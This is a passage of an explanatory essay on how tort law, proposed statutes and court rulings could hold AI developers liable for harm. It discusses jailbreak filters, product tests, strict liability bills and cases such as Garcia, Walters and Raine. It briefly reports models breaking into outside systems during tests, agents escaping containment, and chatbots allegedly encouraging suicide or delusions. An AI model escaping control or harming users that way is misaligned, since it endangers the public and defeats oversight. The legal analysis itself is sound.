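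The consumer expectations test suits this case badly, because the patient never used the model and the person who used it got what he wanted. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of fertilizer they said was used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because they could not show that the fertilizer "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer". The developer could similarly argue that its model was no less safe than its paying customers expected. The test works better for people whom a chatbot harms directly, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes plaintiffs using it alongside the risk-utility test in suits over chatbots.

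Under the risk-utility test, the patient would need to say what a safer design looks like. There are several candidates:

- more training to make the model refuse attacks on computers that the user may not own
- a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look like an attack
- a public version with weak hacking skills, and a full version for customers who have proved their identity

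The best evidence would be a competitor's model that already had such a safeguard. If account logs survive, the patient's expert could replay the attacker's conversation against both models. Suppose the competitor's filter stops 85 of 100 variations of the attack but blocks 1 in 200 legitimate requests from security staff, while the defendant's filter stops only 20 of the variations. A jury could reasonably find that the defendant should have used the better filter.

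No filter stops every jailbreak, as the developer would probably argue, but this does not defeat the claim because an alternative design only has to reduce the risk. One successful jailbreak does not prove a defect, however, and the patient would lose if the developer had already been using the best safeguards available.

Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right concept for much of what goes wrong. Developers discover a model's behavior through training more than they design it, so the real complaint may be that they tested too little to find a dangerous tendency. Human review of suspicious accounts is not part of a model's design, so negligence fits better if the patient's best argument is that nobody was watching the accounts. Adding a product claim could even hurt the patient's case, because when a jury finds that a design was not defective, courts often do not let it also find that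 the company designed the product carelessly. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California court applied that rule to the Chevrolet Blazer.

### Whether a model is a product

None of these tests applies unless the model is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and extends the term to things such as electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way. Braking software is sold inside the car it controls, but a frontier model usually stays on the developer's computers. Customers use it over the internet, and the developer can change it overnight. That looks more like a service, and service providers are normally liable only if they were careless.

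Sharkey replies that courts protected services from strict liability because doctors, architects and accountants exercise human judgment in each case, whereas no human does when a chatbot answers a question. She would let a claim proceed where the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. Scale is an odd criterion, since a toaster is a product even though a defective one endangers only one household. Her stronger argument is that the original reasons for strict liability also apply to hosted models. The developer controls the testing and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, while the victim has little means of showing what went wrong.

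Another objection is that a chatbot's answer is information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which were safe to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable under either product liability or negligence. A developer whose chatbot gave the same bad advice would cite that case. The case would have less force if the model had taken the harmful action itself, for example by running malware on a hospital network.

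American judges have disagreed about whether apps and social media platforms are products, and one federal trial court has treated a chatbot as one. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that developers exploit this uncertainty by claiming that state product laws do not apply to them.

If models are products, plaintiffs gain a strict liability claim for manufacturing defects and, in some states, the consumer expectations test or California's more favorable burden of proof. They can also sue every business in the chain of distribution. A company that builds a medical app on another company's model could be liable for the app, and the model's developer could be liable for supplying a defective component. But the patient would still have to prove causation, and the laundry company would still have no claim for purely financial loss.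 In a state that requires proof of an alternative design, the patient's case would look much like the negligence claim.

Product liability also leaves gaps because it covers only sales and other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan's examples include models that are stolen or escape during internal testing, a developer that lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and a developer that publishes a model's weights with no commercial motive. If courts extended the doctrine to cover that last case, a hobbyist who built a free app on the model might also become liable.

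### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that courts should stop looking for a single rule. They think treating all AI as a product, all AI as a service, or all developers as immune would usually be unworkable. Negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute could apply, depending on what the AI was doing and what harm it caused. They are also less worried than many scholars that nobody can see how a model reached a decision, because a court can judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a self-driving car had a defective design, without knowing what happened inside the software.

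Tort law has been moving toward uniform rules for centuries and may struggle to apply several different rules to AI, which looks like one subject. The difficulty is greatest for general-purpose models, because one model may draft advertisements, suggest a diagnosis and search a network for flaws. A judge can pick the right rule afterward, when the use is known, but the developer has to make most of its safety decisions beforehand, for all of those uses at once.

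Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), draws the line at physical injury. Kyle Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for every physical injury that arises from the use of their AI, whether or not anyone was careless. He sets three conditions:

1. The company can prevent the harm more cheaply than anybody else who would respond to the incentive.
2. Consumers have little reason to protect themselves, partly because their health insurers don't charge more for using a risky AI product.
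3. The injuries that remain are separate accidents that an insurer can cover.

Self-driving cars meet all three conditions. Investment software fails the third, because a market crash hits every client at once and no insurer could cover the losses. Logue would leave financial and legal AI to existing duties, including a heightened duty of care. For physical injuries, he proposes replacing state tort suits with a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and administrative hearings. A victim would only have to show that the injury arose from the use of the AI.

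His reason for excluding investment software also applies to catastrophic harm. A pandemic or a national power failure would injure thousands of people at once, and insurers would have trouble covering the losses. The second condition fits badly too, because the people who most need deterring may be attackers rather than customers. The scheme therefore makes more sense for medical devices and robots than for the risks at the center of the frontier AI debate.

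### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for blasting applies whether or not the defendant sells anything. The Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding which other activities are dangerous enough to qualify, and no single factor is decisive. The arguments about training and releasing a frontier model would be roughly as follows.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
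| High risk of some harm | Models have broken into outside systems during tests, and they can help attackers | Most training runs and releases injure nobody |
| Harm likely to be great | An attack on a power grid or a new pathogen could kill thousands | Most incidents so far have affected data, with little physical damage |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | No developer can block every jailbreak or predict everything a model will do | Better containment and monitoring would prevent some incidents |
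| Not in common usage | Only a few companies train frontier models | Much of the public uses them, and more companies will soon make similar ones |
| Unsuitable location | Testing a hacking model on computers with internet access is a little like blasting in a town | A model released online has no particular location |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The worst outcomes would be extreme | The same models help doctors, scientists and security staff |

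Under the Third Restatement's shorter test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value is no longer a formal factor, but common usage alone now defeats the claim.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) that frontier AI belongs in the category of ultrahazardous activities. He was writing in July, just after the Hugging Face breach. He reasons that models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a fast-moving field. A court could hold both the company hosting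 a model and the person using it liable for the whole loss.

Porcaro admits that the case "isn't a slam-dunk", because the doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage, while most AI hacking causes financial loss or data theft. Another weakness is that his main example suggests carelessness, which negligence law already covers. He describes the OpenAI model as having few safeguards during the test, and the company took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. A model that escaped from the best containment anyone knew how to build would support his argument better.

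Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, including foreign ones, which would make it harder to argue that frontier development is not in common usage. Supporters of strict liability can reply that using a chatbot is common but training a frontier model is not, just as many people drive through tunnels but few blast them. Opponents have some support in the Third Restatement's commentary, which treats electric lines and gas mains as common even if a single company runs them, because they reach most homes.

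**Misuse by others.** Courts have generally refused to apply this rule to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun manufacturer, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be part of the activity itself. The Third Restatement's wording leads to the same result, since a hacker is not taking reasonable care. The hospital patient would therefore probably lose a claim based on the model's release. Somebody injured by an agent that escaped during testing would have a better chance, because the developer was running the dangerous activity and no criminal was involved.

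Under strict liability, a developer that must pay for every mistaken diagnosis might withdraw a tool that saves lives overall. The traditional reply comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam engine that set fire to a haystack. The judge thought that an engine that could not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused harmed the public and should be suppressed. That reasoning works only if the owner collects most of the benefits, and AI developers do not. Some scholars would limit strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, which would protect the diagnostic tool. Courts would then have to decide whether finding software flaws is abnormally dangerous, or only exploiting them without human help.

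A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall them or watch how people use them. Strict liability would hold it responsible for strangers' modifications years later, and few companies would accept that risk. Publication also lets security staff use the model to find flaws before attackers do. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists damage to open-source development among the main objections to strict liability. That objection is weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since the public may want to discourage its release. Another objection is that developers might move into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for whatever goes wrong in a customer's medical app may prefer to build the app itself.

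### Proposals for legislation

Legislators could settle these disputes by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate in September 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's overview of the bill. The bill would make every AI system a product under federal law and let individuals, states and the US Attorney General sue. Its definition of "design" includes training, testing and unexpected skills, which answers much of Ramakrishnan's objection that poor testing is not a design flaw.

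The bill imposes strict liability for only some claims. One kind of claim requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer designed the system carelessly. The plaintiff must normally also prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Another kind makes the developer liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it took all possible care, and it covers foreseeable misuse. The alternative-design requirement appears to apply only to the first kind, so plaintiffs would try to use the second, and courts would have to decide what counts as a defect under it.

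Unlike ordinary tort law, the AI LEAD Act would cover financial and reputational injury. The laundry company could therefore bring a claim, though it might still fail on proximate cause. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which developers could attack as unfair.

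The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, one of two model bills it has written for state legislatures, would declare frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. It would keep each state's existing defect tests but direct courts to consider additional evidence, including whether people could realistically have stopped the model, whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable jailbreaks, and whether the developer had tested it properly. However, nobody could sue over a lack of testing or shutdown capability until somebody was hurt.

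Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If they could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt their case. This would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, because a company with no test results could no longer rely on the lack of evidence. The developer would remain the manufacturer after a customer retrained the model, unless the change was substantial, unforeseeable and the cause of the harm.

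Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) goes further. It would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which removes the arguments over common usage and social value. Its strict liability begins only when the harm reaches one of four thresholds:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
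- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months

The bill would not impose liability on hospitals, app builders and other downstream users, but existing claims against them would remain. A developer that published its model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

In the hospital case, one brain injury is far below the first two thresholds. The $1 billion loss would not meet the last, because $700 million of it was lost business. The patient would have to argue that shutting six hospitals for eleven days was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, which is plausible but not certain. If an attack killed 99 people and crossed no other threshold, their families would have to rely on ordinary tort law, but one more death would make the developer strictly liable. The Attorney General may sue for an injunction or civil penalties,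 but a private claimant must be a person "suffering catastrophic harm". Because the bill defines that harm by its total, a court would have to decide whether one bereaved family qualifies.

A Rhode Island bill pending in 2025 would instead have treated the model somewhat like an employee. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the developer would have been liable to injured non-users whenever the model did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a human did it. Ramakrishnan thinks such rules create odd incentives. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, even if checking customers' identities would work better, because liability would depend on the model's behavior.

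The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It excludes pure information, as well as free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. However, IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so models already on sale remain under the older law.

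The directive imposes liability without fault, but the victim must still show a defect, meaning the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. That wording suits bystanders better than the American consumer test. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The patient's claim would also be worth more than in many American states, because the developer could not reduce its payment by blaming the attacker.

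| Law or proposal | What the patient would still have to prove | Whose losses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or an unreasonably dangerous defect, and causation | People and businesses, including financial loss |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect under state law, and causation | Whoever can already recover under state product law |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | That a frontier model caused the harm and the total crossed a threshold | Victims of a catastrophe |
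| EU directive | A defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | Individuals, for injury and damage to private property or data |

Every law in the table requires the patient to prove causation, so none would fully solve the problem of an attacker who used a private copy of an open model and left no logs.

The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not help the hospital group or the laundry. Nor does it cover customers whose only loss is financial. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. Claims like these depend on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. The Italian legislator Brando Benifei, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), wants a new proposal to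 fill the gaps. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were still divided over the idea in late October.

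## Court rulings: what lawsuits against AI companies have decided

Researchers were tracking more than 330 tort suits over AI in 2026, but judges have decided very few of them. The suits concern suicide, delusions, violence, false statements about people and bad medical advice. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff says the chatbot's answers led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died.

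News reports often call any early success for a plaintiff a landmark, so it matters what each kind of outcome decides.

| Outcome | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge denies a motion to dismiss | The alleged facts, if true, would support a claim | *Garcia*, May 2025 |
| The parties settle | Nothing about the law or the facts | *Garcia*, January 2026 |
| The judge grants summary judgment | The evidence is too one-sided to need a trial | *Walters*, May 2025 |
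| A jury returns a verdict | Who was at fault and what they owe | No reported case over a chatbot injury |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he was addicted within a couple of months. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot.

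In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims against the company, its founders and Google continue. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company. Google then supplied the company with computing power, and in 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired the founders.

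The company argued that its app was not a product. Conway found that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She therefore treated the app as a product, but only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from "ideas or expressions" within it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, while a single cruel sentence looks more like expression. Some of Garcia's main complaints fall between the two, such as the complaint that many characters insisted they were real people. That is a design choice, but users experience it only through words.

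Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The same ordinary rule gives the hospital patient a strong case on duty. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported.

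The ruling on Google may matter more to frontier developers. Conway allowed a claim that Google had supplied a defective component, and another that it had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. The second claim requires actual knowledge, and to allege it Garcia relied on internal reports in which Google employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, and on Google's refusal to release an earlier chatbot in 2021. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not consider what Google did about those concerns afterward. This is true of any motion to dismiss, and Google could have offered that evidence later. But the ruling illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry that companies have an incentive not to look for dangers, since Garcia used Google's safety research to allege that it knew of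 the danger.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller once challenged a drinking-age law on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that a model's output is speech. The defendants mostly compared their characters to those in video games without explaining why the comparison was valid, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

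Conway left open whether the outputs are protected speech. She also gave Garcia time to gather evidence about jurisdiction over the founders, after which they could renew their objection. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, claims more than Conway decided. It summarizes the decision as a finding that the outputs are not protected speech, and says the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement.

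The judge will not answer either question, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the order, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters* went further than *Garcia*. The judge ruled on the evidence, and OpenAI won. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real suit had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist soon realized the answer was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

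In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted summary judgment to OpenAI for three independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT warned that it could make mistakes and had told him it could not open the document.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- He had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

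The finding on fault has the widest implications. OpenAI presented evidence that it had worked hard to reduce false answers and had warned users about them. Walters offered little evidence of what a more careful developer would have done, arguing instead that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations. Cason replied that this standard would make developers strictly liable for every error.

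The judge's reasoning in *Walters* weakly supports Weil in his dispute with Ramakrishnan over whether a plaintiff can treat the decision to release a model as negligent. She was a trial judge in one state, ruling on a false statement that hurt nobody, and she applied defamation law, which protects speakers more than ordinary negligence law does. A judge might be more willing to question a release after a mass poisoning. But a developer defending that case would certainly cite *Walters*, and the decision shows how much a plaintiff needs an expert who can describe a better precaution.

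### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in the first case of its kind against the company, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and cut him off from people who loved him (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI replied in November that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also pointed to signs that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

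These arguments concern causation. Raine's parents have a complete record of the conversations, which the hospital patient might lack. The two sides still draw opposite conclusions from it, because it shows what the model wrote but not what Raine would have done if the model had written something else.

More families soon sued. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy put twelve California cases under common management in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers for the plaintiffs who requested coordination say OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. They also object to features they say foster dependence, including its memory for intimate details and its tendency to agree with whatever users feel. OpenAI supported coordination. Raine's parents understandably opposed it, since theirs was the oldest case and Murphy paused all twelve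 until a new judge was assigned. The pause also stopped OpenAI from challenging the complaints, so Murphy's order did not decide whether the claims were valid.

Coordination should eventually help both sides. The plaintiffs can share the cost of searching OpenAI's records, and a few test trials may show what the other claims are worth. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four more private injury suits, filed in San Francisco on October 14, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated cases. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Eight state Attorneys General sued OpenAI on the same day.

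### Violence against other people

A few cases involve victims who never used the chatbot, which makes them the closest thing so far to the hospital attack.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit on behalf of Adams's estate is among the coordinated California cases, and another on behalf of Soelberg's estate is in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports allegations that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

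OpenAI asked the federal judge to stop or dismiss the second suit because it overlapped with the first. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He ruled only on whether both courts could proceed. A state judge and a federal judge may now reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

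In another case, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company answered that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone. By October 2026, the widow had responded to its free-speech defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling would inform the debate over catastrophic harm more than most, because the case involves a deliberate crime that harmed a stranger. If the judge finds no duty, the hospital patient's claim would look weaker too, though OpenAI could be expected to know more about an account that was attacking a network through OpenAI's servers.

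The most unusual ruling came in a lawsuit by a woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, 2026, and she sued the next day. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in less than one business day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the chat logs. The court acted before any further harm, but she knew who threatened her and which company's model he used, and OpenAI had already done most of what she wanted. A person who might one day be harmed by an unknown attacker could not show any of these things.

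A bystander has won a large verdict over driving software, a different kind of AI. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million after a car using its Autopilot software hit a couple standing beside their parked car, killing the woman and badly injuring the man. The jury put a third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict shows that a jury may hold a software maker partly responsible even when a human was mostly to blame. However, the jury did not have to work out whose software was involved or decide whether a developer is liable when a user intends harm.

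### Section 230 and the First Amendment

AI companies can raise two defenses that a ladder maker cannot. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a lie on a social network, the person it harms can sue the user but generally not the network.

A chatbot writes its own answers, so the usual view is that the developer provides the information and Section 230 does not protect it. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, stated in 2025 that the defense does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. That is a sound reading of the text, but courts have had little chance to test it. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in *Garcia*. OpenAI listed it among its defenses in *Raine*, but a pause in the litigation has delayed any decision. The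 defense would be stronger if a chatbot repeated a web page word for word, or if the harmful material came from a character that another user had written.

Judges have also been narrowing Section 230 in cases about social media. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected the defense and sent three cases over young users' mental health to trial. The plaintiffs were challenging the design of the apps, not just what other people had posted. The same judge had earlier ruled that Section 230 did protect some features, so the defense still limits what a jury may consider. If an app that hosts other people's posts can lose this protection for its design, a chatbot that writes its own text has a weaker claim to it.

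The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle. Courts have long dismissed claims that television, music and games led people to violence, and opponents of the chatbot suits want the same protection. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports their argument that people should be able to create works without fear of facing a jury because a tiny fraction of the audience behaves badly. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticizes Conway's analysis of the issue as cursory and notes that a defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE is right that the analysis is thin, because Conway put the burden on the defendants and went no further than finding their argument incomplete.

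Treating the output as speech would not end these cases. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Law that not all speech is protected, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The best precedent for a victim of AI-assisted crime is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a contract murder manual that the killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which no AI developer will do.

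The defense is also strongest when a model gives an answr that a person reads, and weakest when an agent breaks into a computer by itself, because a break-in isn't speech even when software carries it out. Many of the gravest risks of frontier AI involve that kind of action. Instructions for making a pathogen are harder to classify because they are both information and a practical aid to mass murder, and no chatbot case has yet dealt with anything like them.

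### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. An auction is planned, and Disney has agreed to pay the company $20 million for a non-exclusive license to its intellectual property (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)).

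The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, since the company was spending more on computing than it earned and would have been in trouble without them. Bot Mutiny reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, citing figures that the news site 404 Media found in the chief executive's declaration. The company's revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

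A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. An injured person must file a claim in the bankruptcy by a deadline and keeps the right to have a jury decide its value, though in practice most such claims settle. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. Injured people are normally unsecured creditors, who share what is left with landlords and suppliers. The same is true of a family whose settlement the company has agreed to but not yet paid.

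Suppose the sale raises $20 million, lenders and lawyers take $12 million of it, and unsecured claims total $80 million. Unsecured creditors would receive ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. The buyer can usually take the business free of old claims. Bot Mutiny reviewed early filings and found no explanation of how the company will treat the lawsuits against it.

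The families' best chance of being paid is by the company's insurer or by Google. The company's liability insurance, if it has enough, may pay their claims without other creditors taking a share. Google is not bankrupt, and the automatic halt to lawsuits does not normally protect a co-defendant. Conway's decision to keep Google in the case could therefore help other families more than anything else in her order, if judges elsewhere agree with her. Most small AI companies have no partner like Google. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise far more money than Character.AI could, but a catastrophe could also produce far larger claims.

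### Whether the courts are keeping up

Abraham and Sharkey make the best case that courts can adapt. They count chatbot cases among the "first-generation" AI cases that judges can decide with existing standards. The rulings so far give them some support. Conway applied the usual rules on duty, defects and component suppliers without waiting for a statute. Cason saw that a claim presented as negligence was really one for strict liability, and rejected it. The judge in the stalking case issued a useful order within a day.

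OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after Raine's parents sued, and Character.AI, which had also been sued, barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were not the only cause, but they show that litigation can influence a company long before a verdict.

The courts' speed and consistency are harder to defend. Almost two years passed between Setzer's death and a settlement that left no binding precedent. Judges have ruled on whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech, but only provisionally and in trial courts. The lawyers in the California cases describe a "paucity of appellate authority". Developers can read *Garcia* as a warning or *Walters* as reassurance, but they can't learn from either case which tests to run before the next release. Courts also took decades to work out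 the law on cars and drugs, so the delay is normal, but it supports Fathom's objection about timing.

Neither reading is much help in predicting how courts would handle a catastrophe. Most of the plaintiffs are users or their relatives, suing over one person's injury, with a chat history that shows which model was involved. Even the cases about violence concern a few victims and a known attacker. No court has yet decided a claim by thousands of strangers against a developer whose model may have helped someone the police cannot find.

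One new suit asks a court to act before that happens. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their models, and quotes the companies' own leaders on the risk of extinction. It asks for an injunction but no damages.

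The nonprofits' claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, not tort law. The statute lets private parties seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices without proving a physical injury, although they must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet that requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may have standing to sue. They would still have to persuade a judge to decide how five companies may develop AI, and California judges can decline to issue such orders when a case would require them to settle complex policy questions better left to legislators or an expert agency.

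## Economic theory: when lawsuits deter and when rules do better

Courts have decided too few cases to show whether the threat of a lawsuit makes frontier developers careful. Economists have long asked the same question about other dangerous activities, and the usual starting point is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares liability and regulation as ways of getting people to spend the right amount on precautions. As in the Hand formula, spending is right when one more dollar would prevent just one dollar of expected harm. Four things determine which tool comes closer:

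1. whether the private party or the regulator knows more about the risk
2. whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do
3. whether it might escape a lawsuit
4. what each system costs to run

A homeowner felling a tree knows better than any official whether it will hit the neighbor's garage. She can probably pay for the damage, and the neighbor will know whom to sue. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, contrasts accidents like this with nuclear accidents and asbestos exposure, where losses can exceed everything a company owns and victims may struggle to trace a cancer to its cause. He thinks regulation makes more sense for these risks, and that governments very roughly follow this pattern, leaving accidents like the falling tree to liability.

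### The four determinants and frontier AI

**Knowledge** somewhat favors liability, because developers run the internal tests, hold the account logs, and employ many of the people who understand the models best. But governments hold classified information about weapons, and an agency that received reports from every developer could notice patterns that no single company would see. Developers' advantage also matters little if they don't use it. Ramakrishnan thinks that learning more about the risks may be the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and he expects liability to discourage some of that learning. Developers' better knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them choose their own safeguards, but it doesn't justify letting them skip the tests.

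**Ability to pay** depends on the size of the harm. OpenAI could pay damages for one death or a hundred, but no developer could be sure of being able to pay for a pandemic. This determinant therefore favors rules for catastrophic harm and gives little reason for rules on smaller harms.

The **chance of escaping suit** varies similarly, because a family with a chat history can trace an injury far more easily than the victims of a biological attack can. Losses that courts do not compensate, such as the laundry company's, also weaken the incentive.

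**Administrative cost** usually favors liability, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator costs money every year. But with so few frontier developers, the regulator could be small. An agency of 200 people costing $300,000 each would need $60 million a year. It would cover that cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 6 in 10,000, although the reduction would have to be larger to cover developers' compliance costs as well.

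Taken together, the determinants favor lawsuits for common injuries that victims can trace and developers can afford. They favor rules for rare disasters.

### The judgment-proof problem

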